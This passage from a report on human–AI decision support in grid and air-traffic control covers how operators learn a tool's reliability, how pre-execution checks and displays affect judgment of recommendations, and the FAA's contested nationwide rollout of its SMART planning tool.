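After 20 uses, the operator is familiar with the plan and has probably had no trouble with it, but has learned almost nothing about its weakness from that experience.

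Results also arrive late. An operator may approve a plan in the evening for the following afternoon, when someone else is on shift. By then the wind may have changed and colleagues may have taken other actions, so it is hard to tell what effect the plan had.

Operators don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Someone who rejects a good recommendation and uses the normal remedy sees only that the normal remedy worked. Bad luck can have a lasting effect for the same reason. If an overload occurs by chance the first time an operator tries a sound plan, the operator may never use the plan again, and so never learn that it was not to blame. Excessive caution is therefore less likely to be corrected than excessive trust, because operators who trust too much see at least some of the bad results.

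Simulating the rejected plans afterwards would supply part of the missing feedback. The monthly review that GridOptions' developers suggest for new strategies would be a convenient time to do this. Trial operation could provide similar comparisons before a tool goes into full use.

### Blaming the wrong decision

Even when a bad result is obvious, people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Each of the 26 participants, all video game players, had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many for attack. Participants then had 30 seconds to decide. Each played six games that counted.

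The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack. Participants did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy appeared. The attack adviser recommended attacking early.

After a bad game, participants who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, even when they kept the same defence. They rarely made this change after a good game, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). This reaction is understandable, because holding aircraft back feels safer, but it meant they often changed their attack timing when their defence was hurting their results more.

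Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred it from what participants changed and did not analyse the questionnaires in which participants described what had gone wrong. Some participants did change a poor defence after losing. The "best" defence was also only the one that had scored highest in these games, and nobody had proved it optimal. Participants could see running scores throughout, so they got feedback sooner than they would on a grid.

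The same mistake could easily occur in a control room with several tools. If one program recommends a topology and another recommends redispatch, an operator who sees an overload the next day may lose confidence in the wrong program. Parakh and Feigh suggest displays that show how much each decision contributed to the result, but have not tested any.

### How controllers learn where a tool is reliable

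Air traffic controllers have learned to work with imperfect tools. Procter and Rouncefield describe this as learning a tool's "contours", meaning when controllers can rely on it and when they need to be careful. Controllers learn these contours partly from their own mistakes.

Controllers also learn from one another. They watch which flight levels and shortcuts their colleagues use, discuss the reasons, and share tips about the tools. Procter and Rouncefield consider this informal exchange just as important as formal training.

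Sharing experience helps most with rare failures. In the switching example, a single operator who used the plan on 20 days had only a 4% chance of seeing its weakness. If 30 operators each used it on 20 different days, or 600 days in all, the chance that at least one would see it is about 70%. The others can benefit only if that operator recognises the cause and tells them. Colleagues can also pass on a mistaken belief, and observed differences in how watches use the same tool suggest that local habits persist.

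The tools in this study mostly warn of possible conflicts. They issue many warnings, and controllers can often see within minutes whether a warning mattered, so they can learn relatively easily when the tools are reliable. A program that proposes whole strategies would give them fewer and less clear cases to learn from. Procter and Rouncefield expect controllers to need training in the strengths and weaknesses of such software. They also expect that its behaviour will have to be clear enough for controllers to connect a failure with the circumstances that caused it.

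### Designs for joint learning

The European project AI4REALNET, which covers electricity grids, railways and air traffic, is trying to build learning into the software. One of its aims is "co-learning", in which people and AI learn from each other. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) describe the human learning part of this plan in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*.

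They argue that operators learn little from a recommendation alone, much as students don't learn to solve a maths problem when the teacher tells them the answer. They also doubt that explanations are enough, because people often don't engage with them. They instead propose software that supports each step of a standard model of learning from experience, in which the operator experiences a situation, reflects on it, turns the lesson into a general rule and then tests the rule. Several of the proposed functions address the difficulties described above.

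| Difficulty | Proposed function |
|---|---|
| Rare events | Replay past conflicts and highlight the signs that came before them |
| Delayed results | Compare the operator's forecast with what happened, and show where and why they differed |
| No view of the option not taken | Simulate two decisions side by side without affecting the live network |

Other functions focus on the operator's habits. The software might show which indicators the operator ignored before a decision, or whether the operator's forecasts tend to be too optimistic. It might also ask which signs led the operator to expect a particular outcome. Such questions could help operators avoid blaming the wrong cause, since they would have to state a cause and compare it with the data.

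Hamouche and colleagues present no test of whether operators learn from these designs. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official account for October 2024 to September 2025, describes more developed tools. The partners have built a shared display for recommendations, upgraded three simulation environments and developed "what-if" displays for operators. They have also defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including measures of co-learning and long-term effects on people.

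The results in that account concern the software. For example, one program that learned by imitation performed better than others that used deep reinforcement learning. The account gives no figure for how much any operator learned. The project's planned evaluation studies may provide one, but for now the case for these functions is based on theories of learning rather than results from control rooms.

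### Skill loss

Hamouche and colleagues warn that when AI is designed only to solve a problem, people at best learn from it by accident and at worst become less able to solve the problem themselves. They argue this but did not measure it.

Professional Go players became better at playing alone after machines had overtaken them, so skill loss is not inevitable. But they used the programs to study between matches and had to find every move themselves during play. An operator who receives recommendations during a shift is given the answer when a Go player would have to work it out. The more often the recommendations are right, the less practice the operator gets in solving the problem without them.

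Other evidence is indirect. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, participants with AI guidance scored lower on understanding what was happening in the plant. This difference was measured during a single session, so it does not show that they had lost a skill.

Some seafarers surveyed by Jirak and colleagues worried instead that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. A study of experienced operators would miss this problem because its participants would have learned the work before the software arrived. They might keep the skill for years while new trainees never acquired it.

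Rules on recent practice may not protect against either problem. A UK controller could complete the monthly hours needed to keep a qualification while accepting the software's recommendations for most of the difficult decisions. A direct test would have operators and trainees solve simulated problems without the software, before it is introduced and every few months afterwards. Their results would be compared with those of similar groups who never use it. The problems would have to include some that the software normally handles, since those are the ones operators would stop practising.

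## Checks and displays before a recommendation is carried out

An operator can use a switching plan 20 times without encountering the failure that would expose its weakness, so a control room cannot rely on experience alone to find bad advice. It needs checks that stop most bad recommendations before anyone carries them out, and a display that helps the operator judge the recommendations that pass.

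In an invented example, grid software forecasts at 02:00 that solar power will overload a line at 14:00 if another line fails. It proposes splitting substation A into two electrical junctions and moving a line to a different busbar at substation B. Operators have made both kinds of change before, but never together.

### Hard limits

A hard limit removes forbidden actions before the operator sees them. For example, the search may have found an even better plan that uses a coupler at substation C, but the software discards it because technicians have taken that coupler out of service. A computer can check a plan against a list of hard limits in well under a second, so they are practical even when the deadline is short.

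Checks on a recommendation cover only part of what an operator has to consider. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching. An optimiser can directly include four of them: current and voltage limits on the company's own grid, the same limits on neighbouring grids, the need to keep the grid connected, and planned equipment outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, stability, the order of switching, staff availability and the requirements for restoring the grid. Some of these are complicated conditional rules, and others need data that are not readily available.

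German grid operators mostly satisfy the harder technical constraints by keeping to a default topology that has worked for years. An unfamiliar topology has no such record, so somebody has to check all the relevant constraints again. The software's limits can also be too strict, and operators may never find out because they do not see the good plans it removed.

### Simulating the result

The plan for 14:00 next goes through a simulation that includes N-1 analysis. Suppose it shows that the plan reduces the line's worst loading from 112% to 91%. The simulation can also reveal an overload far from substations A and B, where the operator might not have looked.

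But operators carry out a plan one switch at a time. If they move the line at B before they split A, a third line might briefly carry 115% of its limit, even though the final arrangement is safe. A simulation of only the final arrangement would not show this overload.

The results also become outdated when the grid changes. If a line fails at noon, the plan has to withstand a second failure, which the earlier N-1 analysis did not cover. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes a design for this case in which the operator orders a new calculation with the latest data and restricts it to the affected region, so that it takes less than five minutes.

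### Why a second simulation may add little

A second simulation is a weak safeguard if it repeats the first one's errors. Suppose software compares 1,000 plans, each of which would actually load a line to 95% of its limit. Its simulator makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the software picks the plan with the lowest simulated load. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that plan will appear, on average, to load the line to only about 85%.

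If the control room accepts loadings up to 90%, a plan with a simulated loading of 85% seems to pass comfortably. Running the same simulator again will give 85% again, because it repeats the error that made the plan look good. A simulator with unrelated errors would give about 95% on average. In practice, similar plans share some of their errors, which makes this gap smaller. But the gap grows with the number of plans compared, so it matters most for software that searches widely enough to find unfamiliar strategies.

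Shared data cause a similar problem. In the emergency at TenneT, a facility misreported its production, and any simulator that used that figure would have been wrong in the same way, however accurately it modelled the physics. As the earlier calculation showed, a shared forecast can make a check too weak to justify accepting unfamiliar advice.

| What both systems share | Example of an error both would miss | A more independent check |
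|---|---|---|
| Simplified physics | The plan causes a voltage problem | A full load flow in another program |
| Production forecast | A solar park produces more than expected | Live meter readings |
| Grid database | A switch is open but recorded as closed | A report from the substation |
| Line limits | A line's limit is out of date | The equipment owner's records |

No single check covers every error in the table. A control room with time for only one check should choose the one that covers the most likely or most dangerous error.

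### Warnings, review and reversal

Software may also face a situation that its developers never tested. Suppose they tested it on days with up to 900 megawatts of solar power, and the forecast for 14:00 is 1,150. A computer can compare the two in seconds and warn the operator. However, checking each value separately would miss an unusual combination of conditions that had each occurred in the tests, such as strong sun, low demand and a line out for repair. It would also miss false data that look normal, such as a reading of zero output from a running plant.

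The warning should depend on how well the software has been tested in the current situation, not on how strange the plan looks. A new plan for a well-tested situation may deserve more confidence than a familiar plan for conditions the software has never handled.

The operator's review can catch problems that the software has no data on. The operator may know that a maintenance crew will be working at substation B at 14:00, or that a neighbouring grid company is planning its own switching. A review takes seconds for a simple instruction, but can take 15 minutes or more for a plan that involves several substations. The operator can still miss a danger if they do not remember it and nothing on the display brings it to mind.

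If a bad plan passes all these checks, the operator may still be able to reverse it. This works only if:

time to notice the problem + time to undo the action < time until damage occurs

If a line can tolerate an overload for 15 minutes and undoing the plan takes 10, the operator has less than five minutes to notice the overload. The plan can also become difficult to undo safely. Gardner and colleagues note that separated busbars are subject to limits on the differences between their voltages and phase angles. If these differences grow too large after operators split substation A, reconnecting it may be unsafe. The control room should therefore simulate both the plan and its reversal before any switching begins.

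### Recommendations and continuous support for pilots

How much operators catch when they review the software's advice depends partly on how the software presents it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to decide on diversions, choosing another airport when a flight could not reach its destination.

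All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with information such as weather, runways and remaining fuel. Eight had only this table, and they saw it only after an emergency had begun. Another eight also received up to three recommended airports. A third group had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but did not recommend any airports. The last group had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

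In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The software recommended Hanover, a common alternative with good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of room. The software did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
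|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the group that saw recommendations alone differed significantly from the group that saw just the table. The groups were too small to establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations, since a difference of two or three pilots could easily be due to chance. Pilots who asked about their airline's preferences also heard that Hanover was acceptable, which may have encouraged some of them to choose it.

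In the group that saw only recommendations, just two pilots thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to work out their own options. Highlighting could also influence pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots who had continuous support as well as recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). Many of the faster group had already prepared a plan during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed it. Pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation before deciding. The advantage was less clear when an engine failed, because pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine,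 and by then the aircraft had moved and what they knew about their options was out of date.

The medical emergency also included advice that the researchers expected pilots to dislike. The software recommended Casablanca, but four other pilots had said beforehand that they would rather go to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the table. It was about ten minutes closer, and the passenger was having a heart attack. People may reject an option in discussion but accept it once its advantage is clear and urgent.

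Afterwards, 30 pilots said the software's main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Pilots asked much more often what the software had taken into account than why it had recommended a particular airport. Showing them what it had taken into account could have helped with Hanover, because a prominent note that the ranking ignored traffic would have pointed them to the missing fact.

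Each pilot flew alone, but airliners normally have two pilots. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic or might also have agreed with the recommendation.

### One strategy or several

Showing several strategies might keep an operator from fixing on one, but each extra strategy takes time to read. Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks*, compared four ways of presenting strategies for the board game Risk, in which players compete for territory. Sixty people, mostly young adults, answered three questions about how they liked to play. The software used their answers to choose among eight strategies, from very aggressive to very defensive. Each person then saw one of the following:

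- the strategy that best matched their answers;
- three similar strategies;
- three diverse strategies, including one that went against their preferences;
- all eight strategies.

Participants rated the single strategy as significantly more usable than the three similar ones. No other pair differed significantly in usability, and the number and variety of strategies had no significant effect on workload or on how intelligent the system seemed.

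This gives some reason not to fill a display with near-duplicates, which take time to compare and offer little choice. GridOptions already reduces this problem by grouping similar plans. But the study does not show that one strategy leads to better decisions, because participants never played the game with the strategies they rated. They also had no reason to worry about a hidden danger in the recommended strategy.

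People who felt that the advice matched their preferences were more open to seeing contrasting strategies, which fits the idea of showing an operator a familiar option beside an unfamiliar one. However, people may be poor judges of whether a strategy matches their preferences. In an early trial, Dodeja and colleagues showed five people the strategy that matched their answers beside one that was nearly its opposite. On average, participants rated the opposite strategy as the better match (5.5 against 4.45 out of 7), and those who preferred it could not explain why. In a later test, participants explained their answers first, and the matching strategy then scored higher.

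### Advice and attention signals in chess

Software can also alert an operator to an important decision without recommending an action. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the software showed the best move at some critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but didn't show a move. The players also played games without help.

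Showing players the best move and giving them attention signals both improved results. Showing the best move helped more with the immediate decision, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals helped less at first, but players also did better on later moves. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of best-move advice from attention signals alone, while less experienced players gained less from them.

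One explanation is that players stopped thinking. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another explanation is that the best move took players into positions they did not know how to handle. In a control room, attention signals would address the first problem, but the second would require advice that accounts for what the operator can do next.

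Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested advice of this second kind in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A chess engine normally chooses the move that gives the best result if both sides then play perfectly. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from human games to predict how players of a given strength would continue. Their software then chose the move with the best expected result for a player of that strength.

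The same idea could apply to a grid. Suppose plan X succeeds 98% of the time if every later action is perfect, but only 80% of the time with the operator's usual follow-up. Plan Y succeeds 94% of the time with perfect follow-up and 90% with the operator's usual follow-up. Software that assumes perfect follow-up would recommend X, but an operator who will receive no further advice should use Y.

Twenty players completed 600 games in total. Each game started just after a human move, the engine's move or the move chosen for a player of their strength. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for them than after the engine's, by more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level. Stronger players did equally well with both. Nobody had to read or accept any advice, so laziness cannot explain why weaker players did worse after the engine's move.

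These gaps are much larger than in ordinary play, because the researchers chose positions where they expected a difference of at least 20 points. In simulated games from random positions, the advantage was just over 2 points for weak players and about 0.3 points for very strong ones.

In simulations of full games, the best advice also depended on how often the software intervened. The engine's moves worked better when the software intervened often, because it could then help with the difficult positions that followed. The human-aware moves were better only when the software chose up to about 5% of the moves for players rated 2400, or up to about half for players rated 800. Grid software that gives a single recommendation and no further guidance should therefore allow for more human error than software that guides every step.

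### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed a different approach, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend one. The person chooses which option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it.

For the plan at 14:00, the operator might ask about splitting substation A. The software could report that the split reduces the worst loading to 91% but leaves a solar park connected by a single line. The operator could then ask about redispatch, which might cost more but leave the grid unchanged. The operator would examine the unfamiliar option in the same way as the usual one and see the disadvantages of both.

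Tests of this approach have given mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked participants to sort house prices into three bands. Compared with recommendations, the approach improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the AI, although participants rejected good advice slightly more often. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate whether four individuals earned more than the median income, with a bonus for accuracy. Evaluative AI did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence.

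The difference may be partly due to how the evidence was displayed. Le and colleagues' participants saw some of it by default, while Kornowicz's had to click a button to see each side. An operator under pressure may not click, so the most serious argument against a plan should probably always be visible.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes people make by asking 290 participants to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was present.

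The researchers measured this threshold with the formula:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person finds, *F* is the share of false themes the person accepts, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means the person needs less evidence to say yes.

Suppose half of the themes are real. One person accepts 70% of the real themes and 10% of the false ones, which gives a *c* of 0.38. Another accepts 80% and 20%, for a *c* of 0. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second accepts twice as many false themes. If they were judging whether switching plans are safe, the second person would approve twice as many unsafe plans, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

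People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those who worked alone. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift in threshold, although all the participants were laypeople.

### Recomputing a plan after the operator changes it

An operator may like most of a plan but know that one part will not work. Many tools only let the operator accept or reject the whole plan. Gardner and colleagues built a prototype that lets the operator fix, forbid, edit or add switching actions and then recompute the rest. For each hour, the operator can keep the topology as it is, limit the software to a few alternatives or let it search all the alternatives again. The software reuses earlier calculations, so recomputing takes less time.

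Researchers tested the software over a 12-hour period on a test grid modelled on Germany's expected grid in 2037. Its first plan reduced a cost measure, which included a penalty for switching off renewable power, by 47.3%. But the plan needed 76 switching actions, and the researchers did not expect grid operators to accept that much work.

For the last seven hours, the plan alternated between two topologies, although keeping either one throughout made the result at most 0.5% worse. After further edits, the plan needed only 10 switching actions, and its result was 0.2% worse than the original plan's. The software could not have found the edited plan alone, because the plan used a topology that was not on the original list.

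Gardner and colleagues do not report a test with working operators, and one successful case is not enough to tell how often such edits would cost so little. The prototype also did not display the worst single failures or the short-circuit currents, so an operator would have to check the edited plan elsewhere.

Koster found that GridOptions users could not enter their own ideas, and has since worked with two colleagues to design a tool that would let them. In the hours before congestion, the operator could fix the topology of one substation and ask for the best addition at another. A day ahead, when forecasts differ, the operator could test a plan made for one forecast against another. After adopting a plan, the operator could have the software recalculate it with each new forecast and raise an alert if the plan no longer stays within its limits. They present this as a design and have not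 yet tested it with users.

Replanning also creates a risk that an operator will forbid every unusual action until only the habitual plan remains. The display can show how much each restriction worsens the result. The operator may reasonably prefer a familiar topology if returning to it makes the result 0.2% worse, but has a reason to look at the unfamiliar plan again if doing so leaves a line overloaded.

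### A decision due in 20 seconds and one due in 12 hours

Suppose an air traffic controller has 20 seconds to decide how to separate two aircraft. The display should already mark the aircraft that affect each other, so that the controller has a plan in mind before any advice appears. The software then has two seconds to apply the hard limits to its recommendation and simulate the result. If it does not finish in time, or if the traffic is outside its tested range, it should only draw attention to the two aircraft.

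If the recommendation passes, the display should show one instruction, the predicted separation and the time left. Controllers at Shannon took about six seconds on average to respond to advice based on a colleague's method. Allowing ten seconds here leaves the controller eight to reject the advice and use another solution. Exploring evidence for several options would take too long, since Benk and Miller's participants needed more than twice the available time for a word puzzle. The recommendation should use a manoeuvre that controllers have practised, because 20 seconds is too short to learn a new one.

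The grid plan allows a different design, because the operator has from 02:00 until 14:00.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The software removes forbidden plans and simulates the rest, including every single failure and the order of switching |
| 03:00 | The operator writes down a preferred remedy before seeing the advice |
| 03:15 | The display shows this remedy beside two clearly different plans, with evidence for and against each |
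| 03:45 | The operator adds constraints, and the software recomputes the plans and shows what each constraint costs |
| 05:00 | A colleague checks the chosen plan with another program and separately obtained data |
| 12:00 | The software repeats the simulation with the latest forecast |
| 13:30 | The operator compares the forecast with live measurements and confirms that the crews are ready |
| 14:00 | The crews carry out the plan |

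Writing down a remedy before seeing the advice takes a few minutes, but it gives the operator something to compare with the advice. Several pilots in the diversion study similarly suggested that recommendations appear only after the pilot has decided.

If the measurements at 13:30 differ too much from the forecast, the operator should use a fallback that has already passed the same checks. The steps for reversing the change also need to be ready before 14:00. If a line overloads at 14:05, the operator may have only minutes to act and should not have to compare options again.

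## Approval, gradual introduction and regulation

The switching plan for 14:00 could pass every check even though nobody on shift has permission to carry it out. Before a control room uses the software, somebody has to decide whether it may do so, for which problems, and under what conditions it must stop. The most prominent current case is SMART, an AI-supported planning tool that the FAA introduced over Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended to the whole country seven weeks later.

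### Who can approve a departure

The right person to approve an unfamiliar recommendation depends on what it departs from.

| The recommendation departs from | Who can usually approve it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own habit | The operator | A controller climbs an aircraft instead of turning it |
| The group's practice | The operator, after telling the colleagues it affects | An unusual flight level at a sector boundary |
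| A written procedure or agreement | Whoever has authority to change or suspend it | Two facilities amend their letter of agreement |
| Everything tried before | The operator's company, after an engineering review | A new combination of switching actions |

In an emergency, this authority can move closer to the control room, as in the nuclear rule that lets a senior operator approve a departure from the plant's licence. But approving a plan once does not make it normal practice. A supervisor who accepts an untried switching plan for one afternoon has judged it against that afternoon's forecast and outages, and the next shift would have to reassess it for its own conditions.

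Approving the software is a separate decision. In October 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress sent the FAA a letter asking how it had made that decision for SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked whether the agency had made a formal "In-Service Decision" before the tool began operational use, who had made it, and whether anyone had completed and signed a safety risk document. They also asked whether the FAA's air traffic organisation had chosen the launch date or the Department of Transportation's leadership had directed it. Who set the date matters because an official who has promised a launch date has a reason to accept weaker evidence.

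### What SMART recommends

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, is developing it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. SMART is part of a larger system that will supply the FAA's national command center with traffic data. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, explains that the agency has limited ability to predict how flight timing, bad weather and closed runways will combine, and that it leaves large amounts of available airspace unused.

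The software draws on about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends other routes or departure times, mostly for flights that have not yet left. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

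In the Shannon experiment, a controller had 15 seconds to accept a turn, whereas SMART can recommend sending a flight around a busy area while the aircraft is still at the gate. The recommendation may be unfamiliar because the route is unusual for that pair of airports, or because the rerouting solves a problem that local staff cannot yet see. Like the planners in the TAPAS trials, they may have to judge a plan that the software chose to benefit the wider network.

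### From the specialists to the local facility

In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, an article for the aviation news site AVweb, Ryan (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the software's output and send recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace, and local management decides whether to use them. Pope (2026) gives the same account in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*.

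Other reports leave the final choice to air traffic controllers. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes the technology site Ars Technica as reporting that local controllers can decide whether to accept the advice. Willis (2026), in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool*, relays a *New York Times* report in which officials said that controllers could "choose to heed or ignore" it.

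If a manager accepts a reroute that sends ten more aircraft through a sector in an hour, the controller of that sector has to separate them whether or not the reroute was a good idea. The controller can still turn or slow any aircraft for safety, but doing so is not the same as refusing the plan that brought the aircraft there. The lawmakers asked about cases in which a controller wants to override a recommendation that local leadership has already accepted, and how the FAA would document them.

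Several reviewers are a safeguard if each one checks the recommendation independently. Suppose the specialists, the command center and the local manager would each miss 20% of bad recommendations. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss the same one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the command center and the manager assume that the specialists have done the checking, the probability stays at 20%. If all three look at the same SMART forecast, it would be somewhere in between. The local manager adds most by checking what staff in Washington are least likely to know, such as whether a controller has just gone home ill.

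### The reported results

On 10 November, the FAA announced that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. With three to four reroutes a day, the savings over 50 days total 30 hours of flying time and about 14,400 gallons. These savings are useful, but the trial is a small basis for a national system.

The figures cover flights that took a new route but not the number of recommendations SMART made, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from them. The 180 accepted recommendations could be 90% of 200 or 9% of 2,000, and in the second case they may be the easiest and most obvious ones. The reasons for refusals would be even more informative. A facility might have turned down good advice because it was short of staff, or bad advice because the software had missed a local restriction.

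There is also no comparison group. The FAA was rerouting flights around congestion long before SMART, so its staff would probably have found some of these routes anyway, and only the additional savings can be credited to the software. Rerouting one flight can also delay others. If each of the 180 reroutes had delayed ten other aircraft by one minute each, the net saving would have been zero.

The FAA gave *The Dallas Morning News* one example, in which SMART recommended a shorter, faster route for a cargo flight arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. According to Ars Technica, the newspaper noted that the agency had not identified the flight. Without knowing which flight it was, outsiders can't check what the aircraft would otherwise have done.

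Even a perfect safety record over 180 flights would be weak evidence of safety. If *n* independent recommendations produce no safety problem, the highest problem rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. For 180 flights that is about 1.7%, or one in 60. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a problem. Reroutes before departure are unlikely to be anywhere near that dangerous, because controllers still separate the aircraft, but the evidence for this is the system's design, not the 180 flights.

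A better test would have required few extra resources. The software could have calculated every recommendation but, in cases where either route would be safe, forwarded only a random half. Comparing the two halves would have measured the benefit, net of any delay to other flights if the researchers counted it. Alternatively, the FAA could have introduced the tool at its 22 en-route centers in random order over several months, using those still waiting as a comparison, but it extended the tool to all of them at once.

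### What the critics object to

The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider use. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on 20 December, but the national extension came on day 50. By then the agency had already added centers in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. The earlier plan appears to have been slower still, since Willis says the system was due to go nationwide by 2028.

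The lawmakers' main complaint is a lack of evidence. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, reported for Reuters that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff. They also wrote in their letter that frontline workers had learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. Don Beyer signed the letter even though, as Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, "a good conversation" with the FAA's administrator a week earlier had eased some of his worries.

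Airlines also had doubts. The head of their trade association had praised the programme in June as an encouraging step, but three days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Rose (2026) reports for NPR, in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, that other critics accept that the tool may help but do not expect it to solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

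Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They asked for proof of validation by 30 November, along with the safeguards that would keep traffic moving if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are true, staff who have seen a colleague punished for speaking up may hesitate to question any of the tool's recommendations.

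None of these critics has pointed to a flight that SMART made less safe. The letter of 24 November mentions a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the extension, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause. It blames a telecommunications failure and notes that the software does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The case against SMART is therefore that the FAA has not published enough to judge it. The FAA could answer this by publishing its tests, but its announcement of 10 November did not address the questions about testing and training.

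### Introducing unfamiliar advice in stages

A control room can collect much of the missing evidence before the advice affects operations. In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the software receives live data and produces recommendations, but nobody acts on them. Reviewers later compare each recommendation with what the operators did. This shows how often the software would have recommended something impossible, forbidden or unfamiliar. The recommendations are best hidden from the people on shift, because seeing them may influence the decisions used for comparison.

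Reviewers cannot tell from shadow mode what an unused plan would have achieved, so they need a simulator, which may share the AI system's errors. Shadow mode also does not show how operators respond to the advice.

Simulator training fills that second gap if it includes some wrong advice. An operator who practises with 20 sound recommendations learns to accept them. If five of the 20 contain a realistic flaw, such as an outdated line limit, trainers can measure how many flawed recommendations the operator catches and how many sound ones the operator rejects. Trainers should also repeat the exercise with the usual number of phone calls and alarms. NERC's personnel standards already require simulator training in emergency operations for staff at grid companies responsible for the most critical operating limits, and many control rooms therefore have the equipment.

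The control room can then use the advice on a narrow set of problems. *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that SMART began in "a limited mode" at three Washington-area airports. Washington was a questionable choice. The lawmakers pointed out that it has some of the busiest airspace in the country and had seen a collision that killed 67 people the year before. A grid company might limit the scope by time and type of action as well as by place, starting with one substation, daytime hours and switching actions that take less than five minutes to undo. TenneT limits the scope to a fixed shortlist of strategies, so operators can study each plan before they need it.

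During this stage, the control room should keep a record of every recommendation, whatever happened to it:

- what the software recommended, and what the operator had planned to do;
- who accepted, changed or rejected it, and why;
- how much time was left when it arrived;
- the predicted result and the measured one, or a simulated one if the operator rejected it.

Rejected advice deserves as much attention as accepted advice. If operators keep refusing a type of recommendation that does well in simulation, they may need practice with it, or the simulator may omit something they know. Reviewers who only praise high acceptance will not find out which explanation is right.

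### Deciding in advance when to stop

Managers agree more easily on reasons to suspend a tool before they have announced it as a success. The control room should suspend the tool at once after some events, such as a recommendation that passed every check but would have broken a separation minimum or an N-1 limit. For less serious errors, it needs a numerical threshold for suspension.

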